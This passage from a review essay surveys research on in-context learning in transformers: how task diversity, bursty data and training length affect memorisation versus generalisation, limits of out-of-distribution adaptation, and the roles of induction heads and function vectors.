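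Raventós and colleagues tested another explanation, that the network had stored the training tasks only approximately. They blurred the discrete estimator by replacing each training task with a small cloud of similar tasks. Even with the best possible amount of blurring, the estimator did worse on new tasks than the network.

### Larger problems and larger networks

The threshold grew roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions, from about 2^14 tasks in 8 dimensions to 2^15 in 16 and 2^16 in 32. This supports the conjecture, because the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with dimension. A network may therefore need only a tiny fraction of the possible tasks to learn a method that works for all of them. But three points are not enough to show that the trend continues.

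Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, lowered the threshold. It also made the network's predictions worse, so a low threshold is not a sign of a better learner. Making the small network deeper or wider raised the threshold, probably because a larger network has more room to store individual tasks. Making the main network wider had no effect, so enlarging either network did not reduce the number of tasks needed.

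That seems to conflict with GPT-3, where larger models made much better use of examples. Both findings can be true if web text contains enough tasks to put even the largest GPT-3 model above its threshold, but nobody has measured this. The small regression network had a lower threshold than the main one but made larger errors overall, so size helped once there were enough tasks.

### From memorising to general learning

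Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had found a similar change in image classification. They made their tasks from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they multiplied every image by one random matrix, which mixes the pixels together, and reassigned the ten labels at random. The transformer received a sequence of scrambled images with their labels and had to label the next image.

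An ordinary network trained for comparison received one image at a time, with no examples. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, but it never solved an unseen task. The transformer behaved the same way until both its size and the number of tasks were large enough. It then began to handle new scramblings as well as old ones, which took at least 2^13 (8,192) tasks.

Kirsch and colleagues found three kinds of behaviour as they increased the number of tasks. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all and was accurate from the first image in a sequence, so examples did not help. With more tasks, it used the examples to identify the training task, so its accuracy improved during a sequence, but only on tasks from training. With enough tasks, it also improved on unseen tasks, and even on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images not used in training.

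In the middle stage, more examples improve the network's accuracy on tasks it has practised but don't help on tasks it hasn't. This is a clear case of the ambiguity in GPT-3's few-shot scores.

Kirsch and colleagues also compared the transformer with a network that learns each dataset from scratch by gradient descent, a suitable baseline for the claim about learning speed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 99 examples, where guessing gives 10%. The transformer and the LSTM had trained only on scrambled MNIST digits.

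| Test images | Transformer | Gradient descent from scratch | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7 | 70.3 | 25.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2 | 50.8 | 28.1 |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4 | 37.9 | 18.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs of objects) | 19.4 | 14.8 | 12.1 |
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 14.6 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

The transformer was ahead on every dataset, although its lead on MNIST was small and its scores on photographs were poor. Its general method learned faster than gradient descent, but this did not make up for its lack of knowledge about photographs. When the researchers first passed the images through a network trained on ordinary photographs, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 45%, so domain knowledge and the general learning method both contributed.

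The LSTM's low scores seem to come from its small memory. Kirsch and colleagues varied how much information several kinds of network could carry from the examples to the prediction, and this amount was a much better guide to performance than the number of weights. A transformer can look back at every example, so its memory grows with the length of the input.

More tasks also made training harder. The error often barely changed for tens of thousands of steps, about 35,000 in one run, and then dropped suddenly. This plateau was longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches. When training was limited to 50,000 steps, runs with too few tasks ended in memorisation, and some runs with very many tasks never left the plateau. Keeping the same label order in part of every batch removed the plateau. The network could memorise this easier part first, and general learning followed. So plain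 gradient descent can be sufficient in principle but still fail within a given number of steps, and increasing task diversity can cause that failure.

### An exact calculation for a simpler network

These thresholds come from experiments. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2024) calculated one for a network simple enough to analyse, a single layer of simplified attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions in the input. The problem was again linear regression, with k training tasks in d dimensions.

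They measured generalisation by the gap g between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. A network that relies on memorised tasks has a large gap, while ridge regression has none. In the limit of many dimensions, long inputs and plenty of training data, they found

$$g = \begin{cases} \left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\left(1+\dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c\right) & k<d \\[2mm] 0 & k>d \end{cases}$$

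where ρ is the variance of the noise and c is a constant that depends on the amount of training data relative to the length of the inputs. The gap shrinks steadily as tasks are added and disappears when the number of tasks reaches the number of dimensions.

Geometry explains most of this. Each task is a direction in d-dimensional space, and k tasks can span at most k dimensions. If k is half of d, on average half of a new task lies in directions that never occurred in training, and without noise the formula gives g = 0.5. The theory of shared features had the same limitation. With shorter inputs, the gap is still above zero at k = d, then falls in proportion to d/k as k grows. The discrete estimator would need exponentially many tasks to do as well.

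Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations matched it closely. Lu and colleagues also trained small nonlinear transformers, in which the gap closed with slightly fewer than d tasks.

Raventós and colleagues needed about 2,000 tasks per dimension, compared with one or fewer here. Part of the difference arises because they looked for the point where more data stops pushing the network towards memorisation. Their network was also much larger relative to the problem, and so better able to store individual tasks. The number of tasks needed evidently depends on the setup.

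Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extended the calculation to cases where the test tasks come from a different distribution than the training tasks. When the training tasks vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, adding more of them reduces the error if the test tasks vary in the same way, but can increase it if the test tasks lie mainly in the directions in which the training tasks vary little. This is another reason to reject the version of the conjecture in which more diversity always helps.

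*In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) extends the theory from linear tasks to tasks that apply a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the inputs. It compares a network that applies a fixed transformation to the inputs before attention with one that learns a transformation after attention. The network with the learned transformation usually reached a low error with less training data, but the one with the fixed transformation could be better at memorising a small set of tasks. The number of tasks at which learning beats memorising therefore depends on the network's design as well as on the data.

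### Bursts and rare items

In all of these experiments, every training sequence contained consecutive examples of a single task, but real text is less neatly organized. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro et al., 2022) examined which features of the training data affect in-context learning when the data is not designed for it.

The experiments used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each sequence had eight characters with their labels, followed by a ninth character for the transformer to label. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could either memorise the labels in its weights or find the same character earlier in the sequence and copy its label.

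Two tests separated these strategies. The test for learning in context used two characters the network had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random for each sequence, so the network could work out the right label only from the examples. Guessing gives 50%. The test for memorisation used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the ninth character out of the examples.

The most important feature was burstiness, the tendency of an item to appear several times close together and then not for a long while, as a name does in news stories. In bursty sequences, the character to be labelled had already appeared three times. Networks trained on data with more of these sequences learned better in context and memorised less.

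Raising the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600 also improved learning in context, and adding rotated and mirrored versions to reach 12,800 improved it further. Learning in context required both bursts and a large number of characters.

Giving each character several possible labels, only one of which applied within a sequence, had the same effect, as did using more varied drawings of each character. Both changes make memorised labels less useful. The multiple labels are like the meanings of an ambiguous word, which usually keeps one meaning throughout a passage.

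These results only partly support the claim that training on diverse tasks causes quick adaptation. Variety mattered, but Chan and colleagues varied the number of items, which is not quite the same as the number of tasks. Variety also worked only when examples that help with each other appeared close together. Training on the same content in a random order might produce much less adaptation.

Most of these networks either memorised or learned in context, but a good language model has to do both. Chan and colleagues trained one network to do both by making some characters much more common than others. In a Zipf distribution with exponent 1, the second most common item appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Words in many languages roughly follow this pattern. A network trained on this distribution memorised the common characters and still learned new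 ones from examples. With a steeper distribution, learning in context declined.

LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks with the same number of weights did not learn in context from this data. LSTMs had learned in context in 2001, when every sequence was built for that purpose, and also did so on the artificial documents of Xie and colleagues. Whether gradient descent produces in-context learning therefore depends on both the network and the data.

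### In-context learning that fades

Chan and colleagues stopped training after about 500,000 steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained for up to 50 million steps in a setting that had strongly favoured in-context learning. Every sequence was bursty, so the model could always answer by copying a label from the examples. In-context learning appeared, peaked and then gradually disappeared, while the training loss kept falling and memorisation slowly improved.

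A falling training loss can be a misleading sign of progress, because a network can get better at its training task while losing the ability to adapt. Making the network deeper did not prevent this. It also happened when Singh and colleagues replaced the drawings with clusters of the numerical codes that Meta's LLaMA models use for pieces of words.

Singh and colleagues compared training on 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each to training on 1,600 characters with 160 drawings each, keeping the total number of images the same. The ability reached a higher peak and declined more slowly in the network trained on more characters. A Zipf distribution with exponent 1 also delayed the peak and made the decline gentler, but with exponent 2 the ability never appeared. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the decline.

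These findings fit the regression experiment. Below its threshold, the small regression network also approached a general method before moving back towards memorisation, and training on more tasks delayed this reversal. Weight decay favoured the general method there too. In both cases, memorisation gives the lower training loss, and the outcome depends on whether training reaches it.

Two papers from 2025 address why the general method comes first and why it can lose out later. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* proposes that the strategies both cooperate and compete during training. Its mathematical model reproduces the rise and fall of in-context learning. In the model, the network acquires in-context learning faster, but in the long run training favours a strategy that relies on the weights. The researchers used the model to find a way to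 remove this bias, which was to make the examples match the item the network has to label. In-context learning then persisted. This is good evidence for the model, because it led to a successful intervention as well as fitting a known curve.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes the strategies as two Bayesian predictors, one that memorises and one that generalises. For regression, these are the discrete estimator and ridge regression. The formulas suggest that the general method might come first partly because the discrete estimator has to compare the examples with all M training tasks, while ridge regression does the same calculation however many tasks there were. A network can therefore learn ridge regression once it has learned the general form of the tasks, but it needs many more training steps to store thousands of separate tasks.

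*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) attributes one threshold in the number of tasks to a "kinetic competition", which also suggests that the speed of learning is the deciding factor.

### What does not carry over to language

This result is hard to apply to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge, nobody knows how to count the tasks in a language model's training text. Even with an agreed way of counting, a threshold of 2^14 would mean little for a language model, because it changed with the dimension, network size and weight decay.

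Language models also see most of their text only once or a few times. Lu and colleagues trained their network repeatedly on a fixed dataset, and they say some of their results probably do not hold for a steady supply of new data. The same doubt applies to fading, because Singh and colleagues gave their network millions of chances to memorise 1,600 labels, and a language model seldom gets that many chances to memorise a rare fact. They thought fading might be a risk for small language models trained for unusually long, sometimes on repeated text, but they did not test one.

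Every new task in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues was another weighted sum of eight numbers, drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. They call these tasks "fundamentally new", but only the weights were new, as when a sine wave has an unfamiliar height. They also suggest that language models may likewise solve tasks quite unlike their training text. The experiment does not support this, because it gives no reason to expect that a network trained on weighted sums could learn a different kind of rule.

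The finding most relevant to language is that when there were too few tasks, more data from those tasks made the network worse at new ones. If this holds for text, developers who collect more pages of a familiar kind could make a model less able to adapt even as its training loss improves. To test this, researchers would need to decide what counts as a task in ordinary writing, then train several language models on equal amounts of text with different numbers of tasks.

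## Adaptation to tasks outside the training family

The claim about reach concerns tasks that differ from the training tasks in more than their coefficients. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) examines how a model's ability to learn a new task from its input depends on that task's relation to the training tasks. A task can be new to different degrees. Suppose a network has trained on many sine waves between 0.1 and 5 units high.

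| Degree of novelty | Example of a new task |
|---|---|
| New parameters | A wave 3.7 units high, if no training wave had exactly that height |
| New region of the same family | A wave 20 units high |
| New combination of known parts | The sum of two waves |
| New family | A square wave |

These degrees depend on how we describe the tasks. A square wave is also the sum of infinitely many sine waves, so it could count as a new combination of them. Only testing the network can show which description fits what it has learned.

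### New coefficients and unusual inputs

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on linear functions of 20 variables. They scaled the error so that always answering zero would score 1. On a new function, the network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard method for fitting linear functions, makes no error after 20 examples because the data contained no noise. The network had trained on 32 million functions, but using the closest of these in place of the new one would give an error of about 0.2, so the network had learned a method that works for new coefficients.

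Garg and colleagues then kept the rule linear but used kinds of prompts that did not occur in training. In one test, each variable had the same sign in all the examples, but the input to be answered nearly always had a different pattern of signs. With 40 examples the error was 0.004, about seven times higher than usual but still very small. In another test, the inputs varied much more in some directions than in others. The network did about as well as least squares for the first ten examples, but more examples did not improve its predictions.

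Changes of scale caused more trouble. The table shows the error with 40 examples.

| Multiplied by | Coefficients changed | Inputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.0012 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 0.0008 | 0.013 |
| 1 (no change) | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.043 |
| 3 | 0.0278 | 0.58 |

Tripling the coefficients and tripling the inputs change the answers by the same amount, and least squares would be exact in both cases. The network did far worse with larger inputs, so it had learned a method that behaves like least squares near its training data but is not the general procedure. Larger networks usually performed better under such changes.

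As in other cases, gradient descent alone did not always produce even this much within a realistic amount of training. With functions of 50 variables, the error barely fell in 500,000 steps unless training began with functions of five variables and gradually added more.

### Training on part of a family

Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, withheld a region of tasks from training. Each task was a linear function of ten variables whose coefficients formed a vector of length 1, so the possible tasks formed a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks all came from a cap around one point of the sphere. The researchers trained networks on caps of 12 sizes, increasing the half-angle in steps of 15°, where 90° gives a hemisphere and 180° the whole sphere. They then tested the networks on tasks from all over the sphere.

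Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Networks trained on larger caps did equally well everywhere, including on tasks almost opposite the centre of the cap. This threshold stayed near 120° when the researchers varied the number of layers or variables, but rose to about 135° when the answers were noisy.

This is real generalisation to a region without training tasks, but the region was small. In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, and one of 135° covers over 99%. Distance from the training tasks seems to predict success better than the fraction of tasks withheld, because the threshold was also near 120° in three dimensions, where such a cap covers only 75% of the sphere. With a 120° cap in either case, no task on the sphere was more than 60° from the nearest training task.

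The Bayesian predictor for a cap, like the discrete estimator, can do no better on a task outside the cap than use the nearest task inside it. Networks trained on caps of 45° or more did better than this on distant tasks because they had not fitted the Bayesian solution exactly, as in the experiment by Raventós and colleagues.

With few examples, networks trained on small caps predicted tasks inside the cap better than least squares did, because they had learned what those tasks had in common. Networks trained on large caps performed about as well as least squares. Training on a larger cap therefore let networks handle more tasks, but they adapted somewhat more slowly to the tasks that a small cap had covered.

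Tasks that are rare in training are an intermediate case. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained transformers on waves whose average frequency was 1. Of roughly a billion training sequences, at most about 100 had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The transformers predicted waves with moderately unusual frequencies well, but their predictions failed at frequencies so rare that the training data contained almost none.

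### When a network can combine what it knows

If a network has trained on tasks that use one feature and tasks that use another, it may be able to handle a task that needs both. Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, proved that this happens in a single layer of simplified attention trained on linear functions. Such a network's prediction for an input x has the form

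$$\hat y = x^\top A\,c, \qquad c=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i x_i$$

where m is the number of examples in the prompt. The inputs are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, so c approaches the task's true coefficients as m grows. Training affects only the matrix A. In a direction where the training tasks have variance s, the best A multiplies the estimate by

$$\frac{n s}{(n+1)s+M}$$

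where n is the number of examples in each training prompt and M is the total variance of the training tasks plus the noise variance. As n grows, this factor approaches 1 in every direction with s above zero. If s is zero, so is the factor. The network therefore keeps every part of a new task that lies in directions the training tasks used, and deletes the rest.

Suppose half of the training tasks depend only on the first input variable and half only on the second. Given enough examples of a new task with coefficients 3 and 4 on these variables, the network recovers both coefficients, although no training task used both variables. If the new task also depends on a third variable with coefficient 5, the network still recovers 3 and 4 but estimates the third coefficient as 0.

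Mathematicians call the set of all weighted combinations of the training directions their span. If new tasks make an angle θ with a training span of q dimensions, the expected error is

$$q\sin^2\theta+\sigma^2$$

where σ² is the noise variance. Without noise, tasks at 30° to the span cost the network a quarter of the error it would make by always answering zero. More examples do not help, because the network deletes the information they provide.

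Kwon and colleagues found the same pattern in small transformers with GPT-2's architecture. A network trained on two separate groups of linear functions could learn mixtures of the two from long prompts, but not functions outside their span. Another network, trained on three cosine curves with fixed frequencies, could also learn sums of the curves, even though each training prompt used only one curve, multiplied by a random number.

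### When combination fails

The span rule does not hold for transformers in general. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained networks on linear functions of 20 variables in which only two randomly chosen coefficients were nonzero. Together, these sparse functions span all 20 dimensions, so the rule implies that the network should also learn dense functions, in which all the coefficients are nonzero, but it did badly on them. A full transformer can exploit sparsity, unlike the simplified network of Kwon and colleagues. Garg and colleagues found that a transformer trained on sparse functions nearly matched Lasso, a standard method designed for such functions. The more powerful network can learn a more specialised method, which adapts faster to functions in its training family but works on fewer functions outside it.

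The caps in Goddard and colleagues' experiment also span the whole space, even when small, but only the large ones led to good performance everywhere. Varying the training tasks in every direction that matters therefore appears necessary but not sufficient. Kwon and colleagues' theorem also assumes unlimited examples in the prompt, so it doesn't account for any difficulty a network has in learning a weakly represented direction from a short prompt.

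Yadlowsky and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of sparse and dense functions. It performed almost as well on each kind as networks trained on that kind alone, even though it had to infer the kind from the examples. This agrees with the theory of mixtures. For functions with three to seven non-zero coefficients, its predictions lay between those of the two specialised networks, which suggested that it might be able to combine what it had learned from the two kinds.

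A test with one-dimensional curves gave evidence against adaptation to tasks outside the training family. Researchers trained a network on straight lines and on waves of varying frequency, and it learned new examples of either from a prompt. They then gave it points from the weighted sum of a line and a wave. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated, but when both contributed substantially, they were erratic and did not follow the points.

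This seems to conflict with the cosine experiment, in which a network did learn sums. The results probably differ because Kwon and colleagues fixed the three frequencies, so the network only had to find three multipliers, which is linear regression again. In the experiment by Yadlowsky and colleagues, the network had to find the wave's frequency while also allowing for the slope of the line. No training task had required it to do both at once, and being able to fit a line or a wave alone does not give it a way to separate the two.

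### Practising new combinations

In their 2023 *Nature* paper *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network specifically to recombine familiar parts. They invented small languages in which some nonsense words stood for coloured circles and others for operations, such as repeating a circle three times. People studied a few instructions with their correct outputs, then tried to carry out new instructions that combined the words differently, and got about 80% exactly right.

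Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of such languages, each with its own rules, and gave it worked examples of the current language in its input. On new instructions it did about as well as people and made similar mistakes. These mistakes are weak evidence that it reasoned as people do, because Lake and Baroni included human-like errors in some of the training answers. Its accuracy is more impressive, since the words had new meanings in each language and it could not have memorised them.

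Critics can reasonably object that the network was trained on the same kind of novelty it was tested on. Every training language rewarded the network for combining words in ways the examples did not show. A test language had new rules, but the network had already practised recombining words thousands of times. On established tests of the same ability, networks trained in this way failed completely when the correct output was longer than those in training. Lake and Baroni acknowledged that their method does not automatically handle forms of generalisation that the network has not practised.

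The result still matters despite this objection. Neural networks had often failed at this kind of recombination, but this showed that a standard transformer could learn it from suitable data. People also practise recombining words for years before taking part in an experiment. But the result does not show that a network would learn this skill from diverse tasks that did not require it.

### New families

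Garg and colleagues reported what looks like success on a new family of tasks. They trained a transformer on functions computed by random two-layer neural networks with 100 hidden units and found that it could also learn linear functions, with an error of 0.34 after 20 examples, 0.05 after 50 and 0.01 after 100.

However, linear functions are a special case of the functions it had trained on. Each hidden unit outputs max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of the inputs, and

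$$\max(0,u)-\max(0,-u)=u$$

Two such units are therefore enough to produce any linear function exactly. The test used an unusual part of the training family, so it was less novel than it first appears. The transformer also adapted slowly. Least squares needed only 20 examples, and a small neural network that learned each linear function from scratch reached an error of 0.003 after 100 examples, so the transformer's earlier training gave it no clear advantage.

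On new tasks from its training family, a transformer could do much better than a standard learning method. After 100 examples of a new decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer), a transformer trained on such trees had an error of 0.12. XGBoost, a widely used method for learning trees, had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when given only the signs of the inputs, which were all that mattered. This is strong evidence for quick adaptation, but only to tasks from the family the transformer was trained on.

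*Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 models struggled to learn mathematical functions outside their training families. The models behaved as if they were choosing a type of function from training and adjusting it to fit the examples. They could also learn meaningless labels only when the test distribution had not otherwise changed. The researchers concluded that success with such labels may not show that a model can learn a new task. This is another reason for caution about the "foo" and "bar" experiments on language models.

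### More tasks or more kinds of task

Goddard and colleagues separated the effects of task number and task variety by training 480 networks, each on 4 to 2,048 tasks drawn from caps of different sizes. When there were too few tasks for the size of the cap, the networks fitted the training data but failed on new tasks both inside and outside the cap. With many tasks from a small cap, they learned new tasks inside it but not outside. Good performance everywhere required both a large cap and enough tasks. The threshold in the number of tasks that Raventós and colleagues found therefore applies only to learning new tasks from the sampled family, and adding more tasks from the same narrow region does not help networks learn tasks outside it.

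Letey and colleagues showed that when tasks vary more in some directions than others, error on new tasks depends partly on whether the training tasks vary in the same directions as the test tasks. Their measure of misalignment is high when the test tasks vary most in directions where the training tasks vary least, and it accounts for the limited number of training tasks and examples. In a small nonlinear transformer, ranking the test distributions by this measure almost exactly reproduced their ranking by error, with a rank correlation of 0.99. A simpler measure, which averages the ratio of test variance to training variance across directions, had a rank correlation of 0.96.

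The best distribution of training tasks sometimes differs from the distribution of test tasks. Letey and colleagues calculated that, with few training tasks, a network could do better if those tasks were concentrated more heavily in the test distribution's main directions. A network that has too few tasks to learn every direction benefits from learning the most important ones well. With more tasks this advantage shrank, and too much concentration increased the error.

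Training on varied tasks can also be easier when the tasks share some structure. In Kwon and colleagues' simplified network, training on two groups of tasks that overlapped in some directions shortened the main part of the initial plateau by up to about 17%, compared with training on one broad group covering the same directions. The shared directions gave a stronger signal, so the network learned them first and then learned the others quickly. The derivation relies on an approximation, but a GPT-2 network trained on three types of function together also left the plateau sooner than networks trained on each type separately. Kirsch and colleagues found that adding tasks lengthened the plateau, but their tasks scrambled the images in unrelated ways, so learning one helped less with the others.

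Diverse training therefore helps a network adapt more widely when the training tasks vary in the same ways that new tasks will, and include practice at combining skills if the new tasks require it. Even this has produced little adaptation to families that are really new. All of these networks were small, and most worked with numbers. Yadlowsky and colleagues tried to repeat their one-dimensional experiments with numbers converted into tokens, as in a language model, but could not get the network to learn, so they could not check whether the same failures would occur. Web text includes far more kinds of task and many examples of people combining skills, which may give a language model practice at combining skills that these networks did not get. But we can't infer how widely a language model will adapt from the number of tasks in its training text. In Ngo's example of running a company, it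 matters whether other work gives a model practice at weighing the same considerations together, because practising each one separately may not be enough.

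## What the network computes when it adapts

Shah wrote in 2020 that he did not know how GPT-3 worked mechanistically and it would be interesting to find out how it was "reasoning". Test scores alone cannot show this, so researchers have since looked inside smaller language models and found some of the calculations that turn examples into an answer. They have also trained very simple transformers whose entire calculation can be written as an equation.

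Most of this work concerns attention heads. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token and updates the lists in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes three more lists from the list at each position, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at other positions, then returns an average of the values, giving most weight to those whose keys match best.

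### Copying what came next

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a pair of heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. Treating each word as one token, the calculation goes as follows:

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" now also holds the information that the previous token was "Mrs".
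2. At the second "Mrs", a head in a later layer compares the current token with this stored information at earlier positions. The best match is the position of "Dursley".
3. The later head copies "Dursley" from that position, which raises its probability as the next token.

The later head is called an induction head. It stores no facts about which words follow which, so it works equally well on random tokens. Olsson and colleagues therefore identified such heads by checking which ones continued a repeated random sequence.

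"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this ability appeared abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference in loss was less than 0.15 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) before then and about 0.4 afterwards, equivalent to giving the correct token about 50% more probability. Induction heads formed in the same period. The models also began to make the mistakes expected from copying. For instance, they became worse at predicting "Potter" when "Mrs Potter" first appeared in a passage about Mrs Dursley.

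The timing could be a coincidence, or a third change could have caused both. To test this, Olsson and colleagues altered the transformer so that each key mixed information from the current and previous tokens, which lets a single layer form induction heads that normally need two. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, which they had lacked, and larger models developed it earlier. Removing induction heads from small models made of attention layers alone eliminated almost all their in-context learning. These results are strong evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in small models, but the researchers did not remove the heads from the largest models, where other mechanisms may have formed at the same time.

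Some induction heads can also match patterns that are similar but not identical. In a model with 13 billion weights, Olsson and colleagues found one that helped with translation and another that could handle lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3". The number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. When the model predicted the number for a new line, this head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

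This kind of head could explain how language models learn to use "foo" and "bar" as labels. It only has to find a similar example and copy its label, which requires very little reasoning.

Induction heads may also explain why Chan and colleagues found that bursty data favours in-context learning, since copying an earlier continuation helps only if items recur. Input length may affect how soon the heads form. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a simplified transformer on a minimal copying task and found that the training time needed grew with the square of the input length, so doubling the length would take about four times as long.

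Induction heads probably don't explain all of GPT-3's few-shot performance. The improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens ended up about the same in models of very different sizes, whereas GPT-3's few-shot scores depended heavily on size.

### Compressing the examples into a signal

Two groups found a different mechanism in 2023. In one of the papers, *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson gave language models examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, followed by an unrelated dummy question. They recorded the list of numbers a middle layer produced at the last token. They then ran the model on a new question without examples and inserted the recorded list in the same place.

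With the recorded list of numbers, or vector, but no examples, the models kept about 80–90% of their usual few-shot accuracy across 18 tasks, compared with 10–20% when they had neither. One vector therefore carried most of what the model got from the examples. The vector could also override examples in the prompt. When the answer in each example was the last item in a list but the researchers inserted the vector for "first item", the model gave the first item 78% of the time.

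Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this signal to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task, then ran the model on prompts with shuffled labels, replacing one head's output at a time with its average. If this made the correct answer more likely, the head probably carried information about the task. They selected the ten heads with the largest effect from the 448 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. They call the sum of these ten heads' average outputs for a task that task's function vector.

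Adding this vector to prompts without examples raised GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, and the largest Llama 2 model's from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures count only questions that the models had answered correctly when given ten examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. With the English-to-French translation vector, GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "tous les jours".

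Todd and colleagues describe a function vector as triggering a procedure in the model. The vector for French translation can't contain a French dictionary, so that knowledge must already be in the weights. Function vectors are therefore evidence for task recognition, and they explain how one Romanian sentence could nearly double GPT-3's translation score. But the researchers chose tasks that models could plausibly have learned in training, such as antonyms, plurals and capital cities. The experiments show how examples activate a known skill, but provide much less evidence about what happens when the model has no suitable skill.

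Some function vectors can be combined to produce new tasks. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first country in a list", added the vector for "last item" and subtracted the one for "first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J gave the capital of the *last* country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it had ten examples. The same method reached only 6% for translating the last word into French, although ten examples gave 45%. The successes fit Li and colleagues' view that models can build new tasks from familiar steps, but the method was too unreliable to do this in general.

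A single vector also leaves out some of what examples provide. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a vector as formed only if it beats having no examples and comes close to few-shot accuracy. With ten examples, GPT-J put the last verb in a list into the past tense 89% of the time, but it managed only 18% with the vector extracted from such examples, so that vector would fail the test. Hendel and colleagues had warned that complex tasks may need more than one vector, and they did not explain how the model forms or uses such vectors. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that the vector is a weighted sum of the examples.

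### Which heads matter for few-shot learning

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two mechanisms in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by removing each kind of head from 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They replaced each removed head's output with its average, which erases any information about the particular prompt, and then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each.

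Removing the heads that produce function vectors reduced accuracy much more than removing induction heads, particularly in larger models. Some heads scored highly on both the function-vector and induction measures, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test but left these heads in place. In models with more than a billion weights, removing the remaining induction heads had about the same effect as removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

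Much of the apparent conflict with Olsson and colleagues arises because the two groups measured different abilities. A model can be good at using earlier text to predict later tokens without being good at working out a task from examples. In all but the smallest models, removing induction heads harmed the prediction of later tokens in ordinary text more than removing function-vector heads did, while removing function-vector heads did more harm to few-shot accuracy.

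The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt identified them by their ability to restore correct answers in few-shot prompts, but identified induction heads by how they processed repeated random tokens. Testing the heads on different tasks from those used to select them reduces this bias, but both sets consisted mostly of simple language tasks. The result might be different for patterns that weren't in the models' training data.

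There is some evidence that copying from the prompt matters more when a model has no stored skill for the task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), language models learned to predict artificial token sequences. Removing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to guessing and severely weakened one with 3 billion, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Some of the removed heads may also have carried function vectors. Still, the result makes sense, because a model cannot have a stored skill for every arbitrary sequence.

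Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven of the models through training. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, but none of the final induction heads had previously carried function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the copying done by induction heads may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. Suppressing induction heads during training would test whether function vectors can develop without them. Some function-vector heads never behaved like induction heads, so a head doesn't have to start by copying to become a function-vector head.

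### A step of gradient descent inside the network

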